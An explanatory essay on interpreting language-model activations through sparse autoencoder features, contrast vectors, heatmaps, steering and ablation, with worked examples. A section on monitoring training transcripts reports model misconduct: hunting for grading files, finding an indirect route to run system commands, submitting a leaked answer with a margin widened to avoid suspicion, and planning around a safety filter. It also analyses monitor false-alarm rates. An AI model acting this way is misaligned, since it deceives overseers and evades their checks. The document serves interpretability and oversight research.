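# Reading a Language Model's Concepts from Feature Activations at Each Token, and What Such Readings Can Show

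## How a concept is read from the model's activations at one token

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make its prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody designed to be meaningful to a human reader. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. One common method assumes that a concept, such as desperation or unsafe code, corresponds to a direction among the activations. Researchers look for that direction, called a concept feature here, and then measure how strongly it is active at each word the model processes. If a feature for unsafe code is strongly active on a line of a program, they may conclude that the model represents the line as unsafe.

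Researchers disagree about how much such a reading shows. Some treat an active feature as good evidence of what the model represents. Others object that it shows only a correlation between activations and text, and that the model may not use the feature. Still others hold that steering can settle the question by pushing the activations along the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which studies the activations of its own Claude models. Outsiders cannot easily check that work because Anthropic does not release the models' weights.

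### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), changes that vector layer by layer, and then uses the result at each position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) examines the largest version of GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers.

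The vector that the model keeps at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so after layer $\ell$ the stream at position $t$ is a plain sum:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} o_t^{(k)}$$

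Here $e_t$ is the token's starting vector and $o_t^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ added at that position. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, and several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V h_j$ at every position $j$, forms the weighted sum $r_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} v_j$ at position $t$, and adds $W_O r_t$ to the residual stream at $t$. The weights $A_{tj}$ depend on how well a "query" computed at $t$ matches a "key" computed at $j$. In GPT-style models, the sum includes only position $t$ and earlier positions.

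The vector at the word "it" can hold anything that attention has brought over from the preceding text, so a concept read there may come from earlier words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that small open models stored information about whether a passage was positive or negative at commas, full stops and names, as well as at emotional words. When GPT2-small completed short film reviews ending in "Conclusion: This movie is", it had gathered the sentiment of the review at the last occurrence of "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own.

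### Why researchers look at directions and not neurons

A concept usually can't be read from a single neuron, one unit of an MLP layer, because the same neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to tell from this neuron's activity which of the four is present. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no better. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers' weights to match, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates.

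The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each one its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

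Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present with strength 1, a measurement along either neighbour gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It is tolerable as long as few features are present at once, and a threshold can filter out small false readings. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so large spaces have far more room than two dimensions suggest. How far the toy results apply to real models is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues say.

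Superposition may not fully explain why neurons respond to unrelated things, either. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out by training models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated situations, the error is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

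Researchers look for concepts as directions in the model's activation space. This assumes that each feature $i$ has a fixed vector $d_i$, that a number $x_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and that the activation is roughly the sum $\sum_i x_i d_i$. The model can compute $x_i$ from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, since only the last step, from the numbers to the vector, has to be linear. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For language models, this assumption is still a hypothesis, and the readings discussed here depend on it.

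### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to learn the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, collect the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from as few directions as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The encoder gives each SAE feature an activation value:

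$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along the encoder row $w_i$. The bias $b_i$ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything below zero with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

$$\hat{h} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

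$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. Every active feature adds to the loss, so the SAE learns to leave most of them at zero. The formula has no term for concepts or for the language model's output, so researchers have to investigate after training whether a feature means anything.

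Suppose, as a made-up example in three dimensions, that the residual stream at some token is $h = (3, 1, 0)$ and that one feature has encoder row $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and bias $-1$. The dot product is $2.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.0$. Adding the bias gives 2.0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the feature is active at 2.0. If its decoder direction is also $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, it contributes $2.0 \times (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (1.6, 1.2, 0)$ to the reconstruction. Other features and the decoder bias have to supply the rest. In a real SAE, the encoder row that detects a feature can differ from the decoder direction that writes it to the reconstruction.

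Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

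Whether a feature counts as active also depends on the kind of SAE. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen variants. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any value below a learned threshold. Even with the language model's own vector unchanged, the feature in the example would be zero in a TopK SAE if K other features were stronger, and zero in a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 2.5.

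### Finding features with a contrast vector

An SAE produces millions of features, and researchers then have to find the one they want. To build a contrast vector, researchers choose the concept first, collect texts with it and texts without it, and subtract the average activations for the texts without it from the average for the texts with it.

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

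$P$ is the set with the concept and $N$ is the set without it. The reading at token $t$ is the projection of the residual stream onto the contrast direction $v$, $a_t = h_t \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. For the vector $(3, 1, 0)$ and a contrast direction of $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, the projection is 3.0, compared with 2.0 from the SAE. The projection has no bias or ReLU, so every token gets a number, which can be negative.

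What the resulting vector represents depends on what else differs between the two sets. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) kept the difference as small as they could. They gave Meta's Llama 2 pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for one token, the answer letter at the end. One letter stood for the behaviour of interest, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other for its opposite. They then averaged the differences between the activations at that letter over many pairs. If the sycophantic answer were always (A), however, the vector would represent the letter A as much as sycophancy.

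Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for "desperate" is the average over the desperate stories minus the average across all the emotions. Subtracting that average should cancel whatever the emotional stories have in common, including storytelling itself.

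The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues found the main directions along which activations varied in transcripts without emotional content (enough to cover half the variance) and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. They report that their qualitative findings hold without this step, and that some contamination from the story data probably remains.

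For sentiment, at least, different methods appear to find similar directions. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction in five ways from the first layer of GPT2-small. The difference of means and the weights of a trained linear classifier were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction scored below 0.03 against all five. The layer and the token position are a separate choice, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) labels each contrast vector with the position it came from.

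### Labels and heatmaps

An SAE feature starts out with only a number, so researchers have to work out a label for it, unlike a contrast vector, whose concept they chose beforehand. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually give the passages to another language model and ask what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this procedure with Google's Gemma models.

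Researchers can label a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, then revise the label after further tests. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. It also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on typos in English prose, but it did on division by zero and on invalid input in function calls, so it was not just a typo detector. Templeton and colleagues settled on the label "code error", and added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of error.

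They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about a thousand activating passages for each of four features matched the feature's proposed label. Passages that activated a feature strongly fit its label well, and those that activated it weakly fit less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Checking whether a feature activates whenever its concept is present was harder, and they did not manage to measure this systematically.

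A label can also come from a feature's effect on the model's output. The logit lens, invented by nostalgebraist, multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally converts the final vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses at the next word, and later layers refined them. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. Applied to a feature's direction instead of a whole activation, the lens lists the words that the feature directly makes more or less likely. The "desperate" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues promotes words including "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and suppresses words including "pleased" and "enjoyed". Some lists are less clear. For example, the five tokens that the "angry" vector suppresses most include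 "postpon" and "adventure".

Labels based on top-activating texts describe what turns a feature on, while labels from the logit lens describe which tokens the feature promotes. Shu and colleagues cite recent work in which output-based descriptions better explained the text a model generates. Newer tools, such as activation verbalizers and the Jacobian lens, put activations into words without using features.

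Once a feature has a label, researchers can draw a heatmap. They run a text through the model, record the feature's value at every token, and colour each token by that value. The table below lists the values as numbers for an invented sentence and a feature labelled "desperation", with the same direction and bias as in the example above.

| Token | Residual stream | SAE activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
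| We | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0 | 0.3 |
| lost | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| everything | (3, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| , | (2, 1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| so | (−1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

On an SAE heatmap, "We" and "so" would be blank, "lost" would be faint, and "everything" and the comma would be dark. The comma can be dark because its vector carries information from the preceding words, and the model may store a summary of the clause there. "We" is blank, although the sentence turns out to be desperate, because its vector cannot contain information from later words.

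Papers use different colour scales to show activation, so it helps to check the scale before concluding anything from an uncoloured word. Templeton and colleagues use a scale from white, for no activation, to orange. Tigges and colleagues use blue for positive and red for negative, which suits a projection that runs from negative to positive. Sofroniew and colleagues highlight only tokens above the 90th percentile of activation across their dataset, so a moderately active token looks the same as an inactive one.

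### Steering and ablation

Both operations change the residual stream during a run and let the later layers carry on from the altered vector. Steering adds a multiple $c$ of a feature's direction $d$:

$$h' = h + c\,d$$

With $c = 2$, the example vector becomes $(4.6, 2.2, 0)$. A negative $c$ moves it in the opposite direction. The formula does not specify where to add the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, whereas *What Does Activation Steering Control?* adds it at a single position. A variant called clamping sets the feature to a chosen value $c$ regardless of its previous value, using $h' = h + (c - f(h))\,d$. Templeton and colleagues used clamping to steer with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

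Ablation removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest. For an SAE feature and for a contrast vector of unit length, respectively, it is

$$h' = h - f(h)\,d \qquad\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Subtracting the SAE contribution from $(3, 1, 0)$ leaves $(1.4, -0.2, 0)$, which still has a projection of 1.0 on the direction. Removing the whole projection instead leaves $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, which has a projection of 0 on it.

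### Three claims that a heatmap can run together

Someone who says that the model "is thinking about" desperation at a darkly shaded token may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Once we fix a layer, feature and threshold, whether the feature is active in a run is a fact about that run. Anyone with the activations and the SAE or contrast vector can recompute the feature's value. The calculation doesn't use the feature's label, so the result would be the same even if the label were nonsense.

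Saying that the model represents the concept at the token is an interpretation, and it holds only if the feature's label is right. The feature should be active when the concept is present and inactive when only something similar is, as with the typos in English prose. An inactive feature is even weaker evidence that the concept is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Knowing that a concept is represented also doesn't tell us much about what the model is doing. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and a feature for lying may be active because the text is about a liar.

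A model uses a feature if its later computation would have gone differently without it. Testing the feature on texts cannot establish this, however many there are and however well they are chosen. Templeton and colleagues make this point about their code-error feature. Its responses to bugs showed what activated it but not what effects it had, so they went on to steer the model with it. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, such as steering and ablation, or from attribution scores, which estimate how much a feature at a given token contributed to a given output. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and ablating it only at the commas accounted for nearly half of that loss.

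## The case for treating an active feature as evidence of what the model represents

A feature that activates on varied texts can be good evidence that a model represents a concept, even if nobody has checked whether the model uses it. A desperation feature that responded only to the word "desperate" might be a word detector. But if it also responds to an eviction notice, a bounced rent cheque and a program that keeps failing its tests, and none of these passages names the emotion, they have little in common except desperation. The simplest explanation is that the model computes what they share and the feature picks up the result.

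A feature reading is little more than a dot product, which is too simple to determine whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. If the reading rises when the dose becomes dangerous, the model's earlier layers must already have separated dangerous doses from safe ones. A person who finds the same text alarming may have inferred the danger themselves, so their judgement isn't evidence about the activations.

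The residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions, so some direction in it will separate almost any two small sets of texts. A feature's ability to separate the texts it was derived from is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents. The feature also needs to be tested on new texts with different wording, where it could fail.

### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to keep emotion words out of their vectors. In the prompt for their stories, they banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and asked for actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances instead. In one of the stories for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the stories conveyed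 the emotion.

The ban seems to have worked. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the same prompt and checked 300 by hand. The intended emotion was clear in 298, and none of the 300 used the banned word.

The design also keeps the topics out of the vectors. Suppose, as a simplification, that the average activation of a story is a sum of three parts: $g$ for storytelling in general, $t_\tau$ for the topic $\tau$, and $u_e$ for the emotion $e$. Averaging over all the stories for one emotion gives

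$$\bar h_e = g + \bar t + u_e$$

where $\bar t$ is the average over the 100 topics. Every emotion has the same topics, so $\bar t$ is the same for all of them, and subtracting the average across emotions removes it together with $g$:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'} = u_e - \bar u$$

One of the topics is a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Claude wrote as many calm stories as desperate ones about this topic, so the "desperate" vector can't simply represent eviction.

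However, anything that accompanies an emotion across all the topics does not cancel out. Claude could not use the word "nervous" in its stories, so it had to show the emotion, and it relied on stock gestures. In two of the five "nervous" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print, the character wipes their palms on their jeans. Removing the directions found in neutral transcripts probably doesn't help with this, because those transcripts are exchanges with an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, where sweaty palms don't come up. Part of the "nervous" vector may therefore represent bodily signs of nerves.

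Some evidence suggests that the vectors capture more than gestures. The "desperate" vector most strongly promotes the word "desperate" itself, which the prompt had kept out of the stories. Hollowell got similar results with the logit lens on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. In that model, the "nervous" vector promoted "Anxiety" and "nervousness", and the "proud" vector promoted "proud" and "beaming", although the lists of promoted words also contained foreign words and meaningless fragments.

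### Tests on other texts

Sofroniew and colleagues next ran the vectors over a large collection of public documents and chat logs. They report that the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated that vector's emotion. They also wrote twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, somebody has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and just received an eviction notice. In another, the user's dog died that morning. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the residual stream at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and found high values where the vector's emotion matched the message.

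The "loving" vector was active on all twelve messages, including the one about a colleague who steals credit. Sofroniew and colleagues link this to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. A reading at that colon can reflect the coming reply as much as the message, because the vectors track the emotion relevant to the upcoming text rather than a lasting mood.

A harder test changes only a number. A user writes that they have taken some amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the amount varies from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings changed with the dose. In a second version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, feels great, has no pain left and wants more. At the digit where the two messages differ, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector became more active for the higher dose, and the difference was large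 at the colon before the reply.

The terror reading rises with the dose even though the only emotional language in the message is cheerful. This is strong evidence that the reading depends on what the message means rather than on its emotional words. It is weaker evidence that the vector represents terror in particular, because an overdose is also dangerous, urgent and medical, and the reading for a vector representing any of these would rise too. Separating fear from danger would require texts in which one is present without the other.

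Negation also tests whether a feature responds to more than wording. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In the early layers, the vector for that emotion was about equally active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, it had dropped almost to zero in the negated sentences but stayed high in the others. A reading from an early layer would have supported the wrong conclusion, so the argument from variety holds only for the layers where someone has tested it.

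Passing these checks is evidence partly because it is possible to fail them. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a direction for an emotion that a speaker feels throughout a conversation, even while hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues with 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotion in them. They suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues and did not treat it as a reading of hidden emotion.

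The story vectors passed where this classifier failed, and also gave sensible readings in transcripts that nobody had written to test them. In one, a user asked about section 3 of an attached contract but had attached nothing. The "surprised" vector was barely active on the request and rose sharply where the model wrote in its reasoning that there was no file. Sofroniew and colleagues picked such cases from the top-ranked transcripts for each vector, so they show what a high reading can look like, but not how often one makes sense. The paper also reports that steering with these vectors changes which activities the model prefers, but the argument from variety does not depend on that.

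### What outsiders have reproduced

Anthropic released neither the code nor the stories for this study, so outsiders have rebuilt the method on open models. Their results agree with Anthropic's mostly on how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, an emotion's position along the direction in which the 171 vectors vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant that emotion is, across the 45 emotions for which Sofroniew and colleagues had ratings. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found 0.76 in the Swiss model Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Google's Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion.

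The match with arousal, which separates intense emotions from quiet ones, is less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues ran both models on stories written by Apertus and by Gemma. The correlation with human arousal ratings peaked at 0.45 for the Gemma stories but stayed at or below 0.21 for the Apertus stories, whichever model processed them. The pleasantness direction appeared only in the second half of Apertus's layers, while in Gemma-4-E4B it was clearest before the middle and then faded. Using a layer two thirds of the way through, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, would have missed Gemma's best layers.

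*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting means from raw activations failed to arrange the emotions by pleasantness in any of the small models it covers. Van der Ben and colleagues first removed the directions found in neutral texts, which may explain part of the difference in results.

A sensible arrangement is only modest support for the view. Hollowell looked for the same structure in Gemma's starting vectors, before any layer had combined a word with its context, and found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness, so much of the pattern comes from individual words. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treat the arrangement as a sanity check. Evidence that a model represents an emotion *in a particular passage* has to come from tests such as the unnamed scenarios and the painkiller dose, which have little outside support.

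Hollowell tried the twelve scenarios on Gemma, and the most active of the 171 vectors did not match the right emotion in any of them. The comparison is partly unfair because the Gemma model had no training as an assistant, and Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message, where Sofroniew and colleagues had also found a weaker link with the emotion of the reply. Some vectors also gave higher values than others on every scenario. Once Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all twelve cases. Hollowell calls this result a clue, not a finding, because the correction came after the original test had failed. Still, it suggests comparing a feature's value with its values on other texts, since values from different features may not share a scale.

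Hollowell also checked which token in ordinary text activates each vector most. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The figure for random directions was about 66%, so the emotion vectors do favour meaningful words more than random directions do. But when a top document contained the name of the emotion, that word was the most activating token in only 9 of 148 cases. For 36 vectors, the most activating token was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in the chat logs.

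The surrounding passages usually fitted the emotion, so Hollowell concludes that the vectors find emotional passages reliably but locate the emotion poorly within them. But most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotion, and a patent for a combustion engine appeared among the top passages for both. The sixteen vectors for kinds of fear also shared so many peaks that Hollowell describes them as acting like a single detector of racing hearts. We would expect this if the ban on emotion words had filled the stories with bodily signs.

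These results are compatible with a more careful version of the view. A feature's activity across a passage is better evidence of what the model represents than its value at one token, and a general reading such as "fear" is safer than a choice between "frightened" and "unnerved".

### Monitoring training transcripts

Feature readings have the most practical appeal when there is too much text for people to read. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on what was then Anthropic's most capable model, describes how the company searched transcripts from the model's post-training for signs of misconduct. Post-training is the stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant.

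Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being in an evaluation, and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend). For each concept, an automated process then built pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and used them to find the matching SAE features. Staff added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

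At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts, recorded the maximum activation of these features in each one, and flagged those whose maximum was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic dropped the groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction about a character who illustrated it. Anthropic then filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of them.

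Taking the maximum over tokens makes sense when the conduct is brief. A model may work normally for hours and cheat in one line, which an average over the transcript would obscure. The method also has some support from outside Anthropic. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the maximum of each SAE feature to describe whole documents. In one test, they hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones, including baseball rules in slang and Croatian text full of emojis. The odd combinations could be recovered from the features, whereas a language model that read the same texts found them only in some orderings of the collection.

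The maximum has a weakness too, because a longer transcript has more chances to contain one stray high value. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independent of the others. A transcript of 10,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and one of 100,000 tokens has about a 9.5% chance. If the peaks of SAE features land on digits and punctuation as often as those of Hollowell's emotion vectors did, the token that triggers the flag may also be a poor indicator of where the problem is.

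The step that removes reading and fiction addresses a more basic problem, which is that a feature for lying can be active because a text is about a liar. Jiang and colleagues ran texts written by other models or people through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and their features described the text, whoever wrote it. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same problem when they ran emotion vectors over training transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the top activations came from role-play that the task required, or from the model reading emotional material in its prompt.

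Anthropic describes three transcripts that the monitoring found. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded, which it eventually found. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, and features for snooping and bypassing security were active as it found an indirect way to run system commands. People reading these transcripts could recognise the problem without any features, but the monitoring identified which transcripts to read.

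The reading matters more in the other transcript. The task called for deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to delete them, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. That worry depends almost entirely on the label, because the transcript would look the same whether or not the model represented the workaround as wrong.

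Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used the feature activations as a training signal. This helps preserve the activations' value as evidence, because a model penalized whenever a deception feature was active might learn to deceive without activating it.

### A leaked answer

The most persuasive case in the system card comes from a separate investigation of an earlier version of the model. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated bug, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

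Anthropic compared which features were active before and after the leak. No concerning feature was active while the model wrote the broad search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the search was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. A "point of no return" feature was active where the model noted that it now had the data. When the model chose a margin that it called "tight but not implausibly tight", features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. A tool that puts activations into words produced a similar description.

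This case is useful because the features changed when the model's situation changed, while the task, the model and the session stayed the same. A feature that merely responded to databases or statistics would have been active all along.

The two claims in this reading are not equally well supported. The evidence that the search was innocent is that certain features were inactive, but an SAE can lack a feature for something the model represents, as it did for many of the London boroughs. Active features support the claim about concealment, but by then the model was also writing about how to avoid suspicion, and the features may have been responding to those words. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model and discusses only two such transcripts, so we can't tell from this case how often the features would be active in honest work.

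A less dramatic episode is better evidence that features can represent things the text doesn't mention. A safety filter stopped the model from putting a risky permission into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the permission later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but that they did not show it regarded this as wrong.

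### How many flags would be right

A feature can respond to the right concept and still produce mostly false alarms, because serious misconduct is rare. Anthropic's account of the monitoring does not give the number of flags or the share that held up, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose there are 100,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain real misconduct. The monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flags that are right is

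$$\frac{50 \times 0.80}{50 \times 0.80 + 99{,}950 \times 0.01} = \frac{40}{40 + 999.5} \approx 0.04$$

Only about 4% of the flags are correct, and ten bad transcripts go unflagged. A cut-off at the 99th percentile makes false positives hard to avoid. If the transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even when none contains misconduct. A flag therefore shows only that the feature was unusually active compared with other transcripts, not that the model did something wrong.

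Watching many features produces more false alarms. If 20 features each independently flag 1% of the harmless transcripts, about 18% of those transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) get at least one flag. If the monitor still catches the same 40 bad ones, roughly one flagged transcript in 450 is bad. Real features overlap, so the true figure would be less extreme, but a long list of concepts would still add false alarms.

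Proponents reply that a flag gives a reviewer a lead to follow up. In the single-feature example, one in every 2,000 transcripts is bad, compared with one in every 26 flagged transcripts. To find 40 bad cases, a reviewer would have to read about 1,040 transcripts with the monitor and about 80,000 without it. Sorting the flags into groups should help further. If it removed 90% of the false flags and lost 10% of the correct ones, 36 of the remaining 136 or so transcripts would be bad, or about a quarter.

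This defence works for transcripts that people can read at leisure. But Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, and responding to extreme values with closer checks, human review or an attempt to calm the model. At 4%, this would interrupt about 25 harmless conversations for every bad one, so live monitoring would need a much lower rate of false alarms.

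Human review also confirms some readings better than others. A reviewer can see in a transcript that the model looked for the grading files or submitted a leaked answer. In the transcript with the emptied files, a reviewer can see that the model emptied them, but can't tell whether it represented this as wrong.

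## The case that an active feature shows correlation and not use

A feature can track a concept across varied texts and still have no effect on what the model writes. Critics of feature readings can accept most of the evidence for this tracking, but they object that it concerns how the text and earlier layers activate the feature, while a claim about use concerns the feature's effects on later computation.

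Later layers don't take in everything in the residual stream. Each one multiplies the stream by its own weights, which pick up some directions and miss others. Take the vector $h = (3, 1, 0)$ and the feature direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ from the earlier example, and suppose that the only later layer reads the stream along $r = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$. That layer receives

$$r \cdot h = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$$

Removing the whole projection on the feature direction leaves $h' = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$, and the layer then receives

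$$r \cdot h' = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0$$

The projection was 3.0, and removing it made no difference. Real models also rescale the stream before a layer reads it, so removing a direction usually has a small effect. But a heatmap would look the same whether or not later layers read the feature.

The residual stream can contain information that later layers don't read, either because the model has already used it, because it is a by-product of some other computation, or because it matters only in other contexts.

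A feature may also track something that accompanies the concept, as danger accompanied terror in the painkiller messages. Testing the feature on texts that contain only one of the two can show which it tracks, but not whether a later layer uses the feature.

A feature's label can also describe the text that activates it without describing its effect on the model's output. Suppose a feature's top-activating texts are all insults and its effect is to make an apology more likely. The label "insult" would accurately describe the text, but anyone who expected the feature to make the model insulting would be wrong.

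### What researchers learned from probes

This argument is older than sparse autoencoders. In the 2010s, researchers often studied language models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If a probe was accurate, they commonly concluded that the model had learned the property.

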